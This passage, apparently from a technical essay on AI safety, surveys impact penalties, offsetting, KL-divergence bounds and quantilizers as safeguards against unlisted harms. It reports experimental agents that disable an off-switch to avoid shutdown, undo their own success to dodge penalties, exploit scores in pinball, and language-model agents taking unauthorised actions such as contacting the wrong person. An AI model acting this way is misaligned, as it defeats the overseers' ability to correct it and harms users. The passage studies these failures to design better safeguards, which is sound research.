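An older kind of penalty depends only on whether the agent can return to the start. It protects the vase in the world without a coin. But if the task requires an irreversible step, the agent incurs the full penalty by taking that step and then has no further reason to spare the vase.

Krakovna and colleagues found the same pattern in a slightly larger gridworld, where a box blocked the way to the goal. The agent could push the box into a corner, where it would stay, or take a longer route and push it somewhere it could still be moved. Neither choice allowed a return to the exact starting state. On a scale from 0 for the unsafe behaviour to 1 for the best possible behaviour, agents with the older penalty scored 0 and agents with relative reachability scored close to 1. The researchers tuned each penalty's strength on the test environment, so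 these scores are the best each measure could do there.

### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Attainable utility preservation, from the 2019 paper by Turner and colleagues, replaces states with goals. The designers supply a set of auxiliary reward functions, which need not resemble what they actually want. For each auxiliary goal i, let Q_i(s, a) be the most reward that the agent could still collect if it took action a now and then pursued only that goal. The agent's reward is

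$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i \left| Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) \right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

where ∅ is now the action of doing nothing. If the disk-space agent deletes the backup, for example, it can no longer do well at any goal that depends on last month's files.

The method relies on goals being correlated. Breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves the vase, so it will probably affect some of the auxiliary ones. Turner and colleagues tested this on five gridworlds with 30 randomly chosen auxiliary reward functions, and found that as few as five functions were enough. The full method passed all five tests, while relative reachability passed three. Relative reachability failed the other two because of its baseline and because it ignores gains, and Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five if it used their choices for both. The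 gridworlds are therefore weak evidence that comparing goals works better than comparing states. A stronger argument for goals is that they require less computation, since exact relative reachability has to compare every pair of states.

Penalising gains as well as losses can deter an agent from avoiding shutdown. Suppose that doing nothing would lead to shutdown. An agent that is off can achieve nothing, so hiding from the engineers would improve its prospects for almost every auxiliary goal, and a penalty on losses alone would ignore this. In the gridworld with an off-switch, the agent penalised only for losses disabled the switch, while the agent penalised for both left it alone. That result required simulating nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the environment. A simpler version, which compared only the next step, disabled the switch too. Penalising gains also discourages improvements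 that people would welcome, as Krakovna and colleagues point out.

The largest test came a year later. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) used SafeLife, a set of games based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on how many live neighbours they have. The agent earned points for building grey patterns or removing red cells. Green cells didn't affect its score, and damage to them counted as a side effect. The researchers measured this damage as the earth mover's distance between where the green cells ended up and where they would have been without the agent.

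These worlds have billions of states, so random goals would have been too hard to learn. Instead, the agent explored at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what it saw into a single number. The only auxiliary goal was to make that number large. The table compares the trained agents with agents that had no penalty.

| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Reward, relative to no penalty |
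|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

Surprisingly, even one meaningless goal helped, but the benefit varied a lot. In a separate set of runs on the first task, the same settings left just over half of the side effects. A plain penalty on differences from the starting state protected green cells better in some of the static worlds, although the agent earned less reward. When new cells appeared at random, this penalty failed, and the agent usually earned nothing. Attainable utility preservation is clearly more useful than a plain penalty in a world that changes by itself, but these results don't show that it is a reliable safeguard.

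### Future tasks

In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) look for a deeper reason to preserve options. They argue that side effects matter because we may later want the agent to do something else in the same environment. For example, if the agent breaks a vase, it can't later put flowers in it.

The agent therefore earns a bonus for how well it could do on an unknown next task. If task i is to reach a particular goal state, and N_i(s) is the number of steps needed to get there from s, the bonus is

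$$r_{\text{aux}}(s) = \beta\, D(s) \sum_i F(i)\, \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\big]$$

F(i) is the probability of each future task, β here is the weight on future tasks, and D(s) is 1 when the run ends and 1 − γ before that. In this form, the agent has a reason to keep everything available, including food that somebody is about to eat. The researchers therefore added a baseline. The agent gets credit for a future task only to the extent that it would also have been achievable by default:

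$$\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{\max(N_i(s),\, N_i(s'))}\big]$$

When nothing in the environment is random, this gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability. In the six-square world without a coin, with γ = 1 and equal probabilities, an agent that goes round the vase could still complete all 11 possible future tasks, while one that breaks it could complete six. The difference is the same 5/11. The 2020 paper therefore adds a justification more than a new measure. It also proves that, without randomness, the version with a baseline never gives the agent a reason to interfere with events unrelated to its task.

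In the hardest gridworlds, boxes stood between the agent and some coins, and the quickest route pushed the boxes permanently against walls. With two boxes, agents that had no bonus, or a bonus only for being able to return to the start, caused two side effects per run, while the future-task agent caused none. With three boxes, the exact calculation ran out of memory, but an agent using a neural-network approximation averaged about one side effect per run, compared with three for agents with no bonus.

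### Blocking the benefits of the task

A measure can also penalise what the designers wanted, as with the system that builds a house and then keeps the family out. A larger reward could outweigh the penalty in the omelette example, but it wouldn't give this system a reason to let the family in, because the system earns its reward when the house is finished, whether or not anyone moves in. Designers could also reward the family's moving in, but then they would have to list every benefit of the task, much as they once had to list every harm.

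Taylor and colleagues suggest that the penalty could exempt effects caused by achieving the goal, such as the family having somewhere to live, and still apply to effects of how the system achieved it, such as stripping the neighbours' houses for materials. They admit that this doesn't fully match what the owner would accept. If the house later collapses because of a bad design, the collapse would be exempt because it also follows from building the house, while spending money on materials would be penalised even though the owner would accept it. Lindner and colleagues think the approach could work for tasks with a definite goal state, given a causal model of the environment, and regard other tasks as an open problem.

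Armstrong and Levinstein would exempt one way the AI can influence the world and penalise the rest. Suppose an AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and its owners promise to announce if that stock beats all the others. Without the AI, a random choice would lead to the same announcement one time in a thousand. The penalty then compares only worlds in which the announcement is made. The owners' new wealth doesn't count as an impact, because they are also rich in the comparison world, but the AI seizing control of the stock exchange still does.

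They also describe two AIs that aim a laser at an approaching asteroid. Each calculates one coordinate and cares only about worlds in which the other is switched off. In those worlds the laser misses anyway, so giving the right coordinate has little impact. Both are in fact on, so the laser hits and deflects the asteroid. The arrangement fails if either AI can observe that the other is on.

Each of these schemes requires its designers to specify the allowed benefit precisely and build a special setup around it, so the schemes are much better suited to a system that answers one question than to an agent that works on many tasks.

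### Undoing good results

An agent may also undo its own success to reduce the penalty, which researchers call offsetting. In a gridworld from Krakovna and colleagues, a vase moves along a conveyor belt and will break when it reaches the end. The agent gets 50 points for taking it off. If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, the vase breaks in that world, so the agent is penalized for every further step the vase stays intact. Agents trained with several versions of the penalty took the vase off, collected the points and put it back on the belt to break. The disk-space agent could likewise refill the disk after the meter reading.

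A different baseline can remove the incentive: the agent compares its action at each step with doing nothing at that step only, so it is penalized for each change once. But undoing things is sometimes right. In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The step-by-step comparison penalizes the agent for the predicted damage when it opens the door, and closing the door does not reduce that penalty.

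The agent should undo effects that were only a means to its task, such as a door it opened, and leave the results of the task alone. Lindner and colleagues draw this distinction and conclude that no baseline then available captured it. Krakovna and colleagues proposed letting the agent offset any effect and rewarding it for every moment that the task stays done. Lindner and colleagues reply that such a reward could also outweigh real harm, that some tasks have no point at which they are complete, and that an agent rewarded for every later moment has a reason to avoid shutdown.

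### What the measure counts

All four measures depend on something the designers choose. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. One reaction produces a little toxic waste, and another produces a lot of harmless oxygen. The AI is penalised less for the toxic reaction. Changing the strength of the penalty doesn't help, because the plant either stands idle or risks releasing poison.

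Armstrong and Levinstein respond by using so many variables that a dangerous plan would disturb some of them. They concede that an AI already in control of the world could set every variable to its expected value, so the penalty has to stop the AI before it gains that control.

Relative reachability depends on how the designers describe the world, although it seems more neutral because it counts every state. In the six-square example, an intact vase counts for five states because the agent can stand in five places. It would count for more in a bigger room, and for nothing if the description left out vases. The states could be weighted, as Krakovna and colleagues suggest, but somebody would have to choose the weights or learn them from people.

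Random auxiliary goals were supposed to avoid this problem, and in small gridworlds they did. In SafeLife, Turner and colleagues also tried replacing the learned summary of the screen with a randomly chosen one. The random summary cut side effects by 48% on one task but had little effect on the others. So the choice of goals matters in larger worlds, and choosing them well requires some of the knowledge about human preferences that the method was meant not to need.

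### Finding a usable strength

Even with a good measure, there may be no good value for the strength of the penalty. In the six-square example with a coin worth one point, suppose each move loses the agent 0.1 points and the penalty applies once, at the end. The agent breaks the vase if the strength is below 0.8 and stays where it is if the strength is above about 1.33. Between those values, it goes round the vase and collects the coin, as it should.

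If the agent loses 0.2 points per move instead, the safe range disappears. The agent breaks the vase at any penalty strength below about 0.86 and does nothing above that. A designer who starts with a strong penalty and slowly reduces it would see the agent do nothing until it breaks the vase. Armstrong and Levinstein warned that this could happen with a powerful AI, and that its first activity could already be dangerous.

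Impact measures also face broader objections. A low-impact agent may be less useful than its competitors, which gives developers a reason to weaken the penalty or drop it. Many agents that each have a small impact could together have a large one. If the main danger is that AI gradually makes the world too complicated for people to steer, there may be no single high-impact action to penalise. People may even want AI to make large changes, such as helping to design better institutions. These objections seem strong against using impact measures as the main protection from very powerful AI, but they matter much less for an agent with a limited job, such as freeing disk space.

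### Tests on language-model agents

Language-model agents now cause side effects often enough for researchers to measure them. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2% of runs, the agent did something the user had not authorised, such as changing the wrong record or contacting the wrong person. The rate was still 12.8% among runs that achieved the user's goal, so task success was poor evidence that the agent had done nothing unauthorised.

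The closest test of an impact penalty is *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026), which keeps the form of attainable utility preservation but replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from other models. The main model scores each available action, as do several weaker models called overseers. The penalty adds up how far each overseer's score for an action differs from its score for a cautious baseline action. The penalty's strength rises after a violation and falls after a clean step, which steers the long-run rate of violations towards a chosen target.

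They tried this on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventures that labels unethical choices. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 judged matters such as honesty and harm. These are the averages for one game over ten runs of 100 steps:

| Setting | Violations | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
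| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 |

The method also kept violations near the target in a coding test. It solves much of the problem of choosing a strength if someone can observe violations as they happen and tolerate a few. Overman and Bayati say it is less suited to very rare catastrophes. The text adventures don't test the original hope of catching unlisted harms, because the overseers knew which kinds of harm to look for and the baseline was the action with the fewest violations. The coding test comes closer to testing it, since its overseers did not know what flaws to expect. But the method still adjusted its strength according to whether the code it had just chosen contained a planted flaw.

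Other recent work borrows reversibility from impact measures. *POLAR* (2026) scores an agent's tool calls by whether later calls could undo them. A call with an exact inverse gets its full score, a call whose effects can only be compensated for gets part of it, and a call with effects outside the system gets zero. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) turns the gridworld with the box into a database migration, where the hidden danger is irreversibly replacing the database's structure.

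Developers who train agents to avoid damage have tended to go back to listing the actions to penalise. *RLVP* (2026) penalises specific actions that a program can recognise, such as running a destructive command. The paper warns that a penalty alone can teach an agent to do nothing, so the training also rewards compliance and includes a few demonstrations of how to finish the task safely. Such a list could protect a company's backup only if someone had thought to include it.

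## What a bound on divergence guarantees about outcomes

The argument that a policy close to a harmless reference should do little harm has a precise version. It covers effects that nobody has listed or measured, and unlike an impact measure, it needs no model of the world. The protection it gives depends on the size of the KL budget and on how rare the harm is under the reference.

### From actions to outcomes

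Suppose an agent acts for several steps, and let h_t stand for everything that has happened before step t. The probability of a trajectory τ is the product of the policy's choices and the environment's responses:

$$P_\pi(\tau) = \prod_t \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\; p_{\text{env}}(s_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$$

The reference acts in the same environment, so when we divide its probability for τ into the new policy's, the environment's terms cancel. We then take logarithms and average over what the new policy does:

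$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_\pi \,\|\, P_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid h_t) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid h_t)\big)\Big]$$

By the chain rule, the divergence between whole trajectories is the expected sum of the divergences at each step. The rule is a standard tool. *Bandits and Experts in Metric Spaces* (2013), for example, uses it to prove limits on learning algorithms. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) applies it to everything an agent does in its lifetime. The paper takes the largest divergence over all the observations the agent might receive, so its bound holds in any environment.

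The second step is the data-processing inequality. If we put two distributions through the same process, the divergence between the results is never larger than the divergence we started with. The world is such a process: it turns trajectories into outcomes, perhaps with some randomness, and does so in the same way whichever policy chose the actions. For any outcome o,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_\pi(o) \,\|\, P_{\text{ref}}(o)\big) \le D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_\pi \,\|\, P_{\text{ref}})$$

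A two-step example shows both results. The disk-space agent first opens either the cache folder or the backup folder, then decides whether to delete the contents. The reference policy opens the backup folder 10% of the time and, when it does, deletes the contents 10% of the time. A new policy raises both probabilities to 50% but behaves the same as the reference in the cache folder. The first step contributes 0.51 nats of divergence. The second also contributes 0.51 nats, but only in the half of runs that reach the backup folder, so the total is 0.77 nats. The chance of losing the backup rises from 1% to 25%, and the divergence between those two chances is 0.60 nats, which is less than the total.

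The outcome can be anything the agent affects, including the state of the server a year later or the air pressure in Dhaka. Taylor and colleagues described impact as the divergence between the distributions of some chosen variables under a policy and under a null policy. If we use KL divergence and replace the null policy with the reference policy, a KL budget puts an upper limit on this impact for any set of variables, so the designers don't have to choose any.

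The theorem assumes that both policies act in the same environment. If users trust a newly trained model more and give it wider permissions, they have changed the environment, and the bound no longer applies.

### How likely a rare disaster can become

To apply this to a single bad event, we only need to ask whether the event happens. *Rounding via Low Dimensional Embeddings* (2022), a paper in theoretical computer science, uses the inequality in this way. Let p be the event's probability under the reference and p′ its probability under the new policy. With a KL budget of B nats,

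$$p' \ln\frac{p'}{p} + (1-p') \ln\frac{1-p'}{1-p} \;\le\; B$$

Solving for the largest p′ gives the worst case. For an event with a reference probability of one in a million, the results are:

| KL budget (nats) | Highest possible probability of the event | Increase over the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0016 | 1,600-fold |
| 0.1 | 0.012 | 12,000-fold |
| 1 | 0.095 | 95,000-fold |
| 2.3 | 0.20 | 200,000-fold |
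| 13.8 | 1 | 1,000,000-fold |

If the event depends only on the agent's actions, some policy reaches each of these limits. The policy for a budget of one nat causes the disaster in 9.5% of runs. In the other runs, it behaves just as the reference does when no disaster happens.

Cohen and colleagues argue that a bound on KL divergence keeps very bad outcomes very unlikely if they are unlikely under the reference policy. The table supports this claim for a bound of 0.01 nats, but much less so for the bounds common in language-model training, where choosing the best of 1,000 responses gives a divergence of about six nats.

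Making the disaster rarer under the reference helps surprisingly little. *Learning Communities in the Presence of Errors* (2015), which is about finding groups in networks, contains a simple formula that shows why. In nats, it is

$$p' \le \max\left(\frac{2B}{\ln(1/p) + \ln 2},\; e\sqrt{2p}\right)$$

The first term depends on the reference probability only through its logarithm. At a divergence of one nat, the formula gives an upper limit of 0.14 on the probability of the one-in-a-million event, somewhat above the exact limit of 0.095. If the reference policy were a thousand times safer, with a probability of one in a billion, the exact limit would fall only to 0.059.

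Even so, KL divergence is a better choice than some obvious alternatives. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies assign to the same event. Cohen and colleagues show that limiting it gives bad results even when the reference is perfect. With a limit of 0.1, for instance, a policy could spend 10% of runs doing something that the reference would never do. Any finite limit on KL divergence would rule this out, because the policy's KL divergence from the reference would be infinite.

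### Limits on average harm

A company may care more about its expected losses than about one particular disaster. If there is a maximum loss, Pinsker's inequality gives a limit. It bounds the total variation distance, and so the change in any event's probability:

$$|p' - p| \le \sqrt{B/2}$$

If one run of the agent can cost the company at most $10,000, a budget of 0.02 nats limits the increase in expected loss to $1,000. The inequality is much too loose for rare events. At 0.01 nats, it allows the probability of a one-in-a-million event to rise to 7%, while the true limit is 0.16%. At two nats or more, the inequality gives no protection, because it allows two probabilities to differ by one, which is the most they can ever differ.

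Without a maximum loss, we can use the Donsker–Varadhan bound, which follows from the formula for the best penalised policy. That formula implied that no policy can make the average reward, minus β times the divergence, larger than β ln Z. If we put the harm h in place of the reward and any positive number t in place of β, we get

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[h] \;\le\; t\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + t \ln \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{h/t}\big]$$

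The last term is an average of exponentials, so a few enormous harms can dominate it. If harm under the reference has tails no heavier than those of a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best choice of t gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[h] \le \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[h] + \sigma\sqrt{2B}$$

Suppose the reference policy causes ten minutes of server downtime per run on average, with a standard deviation of five minutes. A policy within a budget of two nats can cause at most 20 minutes on average. If harm has heavy tails, the average of exp(t × harm) under the reference can be infinite for every positive t, and then the budget does not limit average harm.

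*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves the same inequality for rewards. When rewards have light tails under the reference policy, no training method can raise average reward faster than the square root of the divergence. This helps explain why average reward often rises with that square root, which the Bayesian reading of the penalty did not explain.

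Together, the two results pose a small problem for safety. If reward and harm both have light tails, a budget that lets the average reward rise by two standard deviations also lets the average harm rise by two. Whether harm does rise depends on what the reward favours, which the budget doesn't control. Light tails are also hard to verify, because a disaster that happens once in a million runs will probably not appear in a sample of ten thousand.

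### Capping every ratio

Under the policy that causes the disaster in 9.5% of runs, the log-ratio is about 11.5 in those runs and about −0.1 in all the others. A KL budget limits only the average over runs, which is one nat.

A stricter rule would cap the ratio for every trajectory separately. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) compare the two kinds of limit in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*. They want to stop a model from reproducing a copyrighted work, and their reference is a "safe" model trained without it. If no output is more than M times as likely under the new model as under the safe one, it follows directly that no set of outputs is either. A limit on the KL divergence gives a similar result only if the log-ratio nearly always stays close to its average. They have to add the probability that it doesn't to the bound, and in the example above that probability is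 9.5%, which accounts for all of the danger.

The best-known method built on a cap of this kind is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed in 2015. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the problem with the example of a program that tries to win money on the stock market even if this crashes the market. A quantilizer samples from the best fraction q of the reference distribution (the top 10% for q = 0.1) and keeps the reference's relative probabilities within that group.

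No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the reference. For any cost c(a) that is never negative, it follows that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quant}}[c] = \sum_a \pi_{\text{quant}}(a)\, c(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{q}\, c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[c]$$

A quantilizer gives no action more than 1/q times its probability under the reference policy, so its expected cost is at most 1/q times the reference's. This holds even for costs that nobody has thought of, and however heavy-tailed the costs are. Taylor also proved that no policy with the same cap gets a higher average score, because the quantilizer gives the best actions all the probability the cap allows and continues down the ranking until no probability is left.

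When the top 10% can be separated exactly, every action in it becomes ten times as likely, so the KL divergence is ln 10, or 2.3 nats. The one-in-a-million event then has a probability of at most one in 100,000. An arbitrary policy with the same divergence can give that event a probability of up to 0.20, which is 20,000 times that limit.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, divides true performance into the score and an unknown part that the designers left out. If the unknown part can only be a loss, and the reference loses at most k on average, the quantilizer loses at most k/q on average, and no other strategy has a better guarantee. If the unknown part can also be a large gain, quantilization may not guarantee any level of overall performance, leaving exact imitation of the reference as the only strategy that does.

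A reference policy might sometimes delete a valuable file but just as often notice a failing disk and warn somebody, so that its average effect is fine. A quantilizer that ranks plans by free disk space may drop the warnings and keep the deletions. The bound on divergence still limits how likely the deletions are, but the quantilizer's average effect may be bad even though the reference policy's is fine.

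Carey also tried the method on a car stuck between two hills, a hopping robot and a game of pinball. Each had a score that an agent could exploit. In pinball, an agent could keep the ball bouncing between two bumpers indefinitely. Agents trained only on the score exploited it in all three environments, and the quantilizers did better on the true objective. But quantilization improved substantially on plain imitation of the human demonstrations only for the hopping robot at q = 0.01, and it did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two environments. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball, so the experiments are better evidence against unrestrained optimisation than for the guarantee.

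### Quantilization by accident

The comparison between 0.20 and one in 100,000 is unfair to KL penalties in one respect. Training aims for the best policy under the penalty, and that policy behaves much better than an arbitrary policy within the budget might.

The optimum multiplies each response's reference probability by e^{r/β}/Z. Since Z is an average of e^{r/β} under the reference, it can't be smaller than the value for the lowest reward. So if rewards lie between r_min and r_max,

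$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} \le \exp\left(\frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\beta}\right)$$

This caps every ratio, as a quantilizer does. In the essay example at β = 2, the cap is about 4.5, and extravagant praise became about 3.5 times as likely.

Cohen and colleagues call quantilization a closely related approach. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that fine-tuned language models act a lot like quantilizers. Some people in the same discussions make the stronger claim that developers added the KL penalty only to keep the text readable and so arrived at quantilization by accident.

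This is only part of the history, because developers also wanted to keep the policy where the reward model is reliable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a long treatment of deep learning theory, gives both reasons. The second is similar to the argument for quantilizers, which assumes that the score is roughly accurate for ordinary behaviour but untrustworthy at the extremes.

The mathematical half of the claim is exactly true in one important case, when the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. As β shrinks, the optimum approaches the reference restricted to passing responses. If the reference passes 10% of the time, that limit is a 10% quantilizer, which makes no response more than ten times as likely as it is under the reference. The same cap holds for larger β because Z is at least 0.1 × e^{1/β}. On a task that the reference passes once in 10,000 attempts, the cap is a factor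 of 10,000. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* recommends using a smoothed version of this pass-or-fail score to build a quantilizer.

With graded rewards the two methods differ. This table compares a 10% quantilizer for the essay example with the KL-penalised optimum at β ≈ 0.64, where the divergences are the same:

| Response | Proxy reward | Reference | 10% quantilizer | KL-penalised optimum |
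|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief comment | 1 | 60% | 0% | 17% |
| Detailed critique | 2 | 39% | 90% | 53% |
| Extravagant praise | 4 | 1% | 10% | 30% |
| *Divergence from reference (nats)* | | 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| *Average proxy reward* | | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.4 |

At the same divergence, the KL-penalised policy earns more proxy reward than the quantilizer, but it praises three times as many essays. The quantilizer treats a response slightly above its threshold the same as one with an enormous score. The KL-penalised policy weights responses exponentially by proxy reward, so it favours the enormous score, which is also the one most likely to be a mistake.

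According to a comment on the same post, almost every way of restraining a policy is optimal against some adversary who is allowed to make the score wrong, so the choice between methods should depend on which adversary's errors resemble the real ones. A quantilizer's adversary can choose any overestimates whose plain average under the reference policy is small, while a KL penalty's adversary must keep the exponential average small. If an overestimate affects one response in a million and β is 1, a limit of one point on the plain average allows an error of up to a million points, but a limit of one on the logarithm of the exponential average allows an error of only about 14. KL penalties are therefore a good defence against many modest errors, and quantilizers are the better defence against a rare, very large one.

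The cap on the KL-penalised optimum is also weaker in practice than it looks. Mroueh notes that most reward models have no maximum output, so r_max may not exist unless developers clip the scores. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, a typical β of 0.05 gives a general cap of e²⁰, about 485 million, which does not restrict a one-in-a-million event.

*From Approximation to Emergence* points out that PPO and similar algorithms only approximate the optimum. Even a small shortfall can remove most of the guarantee. If a policy's penalised score is δ below the maximum, its divergence from the optimum is δ/β. In the pass-or-fail task with a 10% pass rate and β at 0.1, the one-in-a-million event has a probability of at most one in 100,000 at the optimum. A policy that scores 0.01 less can be 0.1 nats away from the optimum, which is enough to raise the event's probability to 1.6%.

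The penalty must also keep the policy random. KL divergence includes a reward for varied behaviour. Without that reward, an agent that maximises its score plus a bonus for actions common under the reference will settle on one action. *when to use quantilization*, another LessWrong post, warns that there is no useful limit on the harm such an agent can do, because that one action might account for all the hidden harm.

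Resetting the reference weakens the cap further. *Recursive Quantilizers II* makes this point about quantilizers that choose other quantilizers. If the reference has a probability c of catastrophe, one round of quantilization can raise it to c/q, and each further round can divide it by q again. After six rounds at q = 0.1, a one-in-a-million event may become certain. The recipes that repeatedly reset the reference for a KL penalty have the same problem, and those with no penalty to a fixed reference have no such cap.

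Developers can put a firm cap on the probability of a disastrous response by using best-of-n sampling. It can produce such a response only if at least one of its n draws from the reference was disastrous, so the probability is at most n times the reference's, whatever the reward model does. For n = 1,000, the probability of the one-in-a-million event stays below one in a thousand, while an arbitrary policy with the same divergence of 5.9 nats could raise it to 0.48. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) adds some randomness to the final choice and proves that the result converges to the KL-penalised optimum as n grows. This method also keeps the probability to at most n times the reference's. Sampling in this way comes closer to Taylor's guarantee than training with a penalty does, but it requires n times as much computation for every answer.

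The claim that KL penalties are quantilization by accident is fair for the ideal optimum when rewards are pass-or-fail, but misleading for trained models, because a measured KL divergence doesn't show that any particular probability ratio is small.

### The reference's own harm and the total budget

Each of these limits is either a multiple of the harm the reference already does or that harm plus some amount. If the reference deletes the backup in one run out of 1,000, a 10% quantilizer may delete it in one out of 100. A company that runs the agent 500 times a year could lose five backups a year on average. Taylor and colleagues consider this the main difficulty with quantilizers, because the reference must be safe to sample from at random, and a random choice from its top 1% must still be good enough to do the job. The guarantee rules nothing out if the reference causes disasters more often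 than it produces plans as good as the designers need.

A policy can also be close to the reference but far from the people the reference imitates. Suppose a trusted person never deletes backups, while a model trained on that person's behaviour does so once in a thousand runs. The person's divergence from the model is only 0.001 nats, so by the usual standard the model is an excellent imitation. A new policy identical to the model has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the person. Cohen and colleagues use a similar example to show that KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, so two small divergences don't limit the size of the third.

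The budget also has to cover the whole run, while developers may report the divergence as an average per token. The first row of the table of disasters allows 0.01 nats in total. An average of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 14 nats over 1,400 tokens, enough to make the one-in-a-million event certain. To get the first row's protection over a run of 10,000 tokens, a developer would have to keep the average to a millionth of a nat per token. Quantilizers have the same weakness if they choose each step separately. Sampling from the better half of the options makes each action at most twice as likely, but after 20 steps a particular sequence can be a million times as likely as before.

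## Harmless changes that cost much and harmful changes that cost little

A KL budget limits how much harm a policy can add, but harmless changes can use up the whole budget, while seriously damaging ones may use only a small part of it. This happens because the divergence depends only on how probable each text is under the two policies, not on the text's consequences.

### Meaning and wording

Suppose we sort every text a model could write into groups with the same meaning, so that each text y has exactly one meaning m. The probability of a text is then the probability of its meaning times the probability of that wording given the meaning:

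$$\pi(y) = \pi(m)\,\pi(y \mid m)$$

The reference's probabilities factor in the same way. When we divide one by the other, take the logarithm and average over what the new policy writes, we get

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(m) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(m)\big)}_{\text{meaning}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{m \sim \pi}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid m) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid m)\big)\Big]}_{\text{wording}}$$

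The chain rule can be applied to meaning and wording instead of successive steps, which splits the divergence into a part for each. Neither part can be negative, so rewording adds to the total even if the meaning stays the same.

For the agent that frees disk space, the meaning is which folder it empties, and the wording is the language of its log. Suppose the reference policy clears the cache in 99% of runs and deletes the backup in 1%, and whichever it does, it writes the log in Latin once in 1,000 runs.

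| New policy | Meaning (nats) | Wording (nats) | Total (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses folders as before, always writes in Latin | 0 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Always deletes the backup, writes logs as before | 4.6 | 0 | 4.6 |

The policy that switches to Latin does no more damage than the reference policy, but its divergence is 1.5 times that of the policy that always destroys the backup.

A fixed opening phrase can produce an even larger divergence. If the reference policy begins a reply with some harmless phrase one time in a billion, a policy that always begins with it has a divergence of ln(10⁹), or 20.7 nats.

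This often does not matter. Two responses with equal rewards keep the ratio of probabilities they had under the reference policy, so if the reward depends only on meaning, the optimal policy does not change how each meaning is worded, and the wording part of the divergence is zero. It matters when designers want a particular wording. Suppose a company gives a reward of 1 to replies that open with its chosen phrase and 0 to all others. With β at 0.05, the optimal policy uses the phrase in only about a third of its replies. The company can easily get around this, for example by having ordinary software add the phrase afterwards.

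The problem is harder to fix with a divergence budget, because any budget large enough to allow the opening phrase also allows the agent to make a one-in-a-billion disaster certain. For the same reason, high divergence is a poor warning sign, since picking up a verbal habit and starting to delete backups can produce the same divergence.

In principle, a developer could penalise only the part of the divergence that concerns meaning. The developer would have to find the probability of each meaning under both policies, either by adding up the probabilities of all its wordings or by sorting a large sample of texts by meaning. Even a large sample would probably contain none of the rare disasters that matter most.

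### Penalties that recognise similar words

*Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Na, Na and colleagues, 2026) proposes a remedy that takes less compute. In its example, a model names the animal in a picture of a small cat. The reference nearly always answers "cat", one new policy answers "kitten" and another answers "table". KL divergence is infinite for both new policies because each gives an answer that the reference never gives. Under other common divergences, the two policies are equally far from the reference, although "kitten" is nearly right and "table" is absurd.

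Their penalty uses the Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance, which Taylor and colleagues suggested for measuring impact. It weights each shift of probability between two tokens by the distance between their embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens inside the model. Shifting probability from "cat" to "kitten" therefore adds little to the penalty, while shifting it to "table" adds much more. An exact calculation over the whole vocabulary would take too long, so the researchers approximate it using the most likely tokens, which makes each training step only 2.5% slower.

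They trained the small Gemma-2B to summarise posts and hold conversations, tuning the strength of each penalty separately, and used GPT-4 to compare the results. GPT-4 chose the new penalty's output over the KL version's in about 61% of comparisons on both tasks, but in only 53% for summaries from a 7-billion-parameter model. On a set of programming problems, the share of correct solutions rose from 8.3% to 8.8%.

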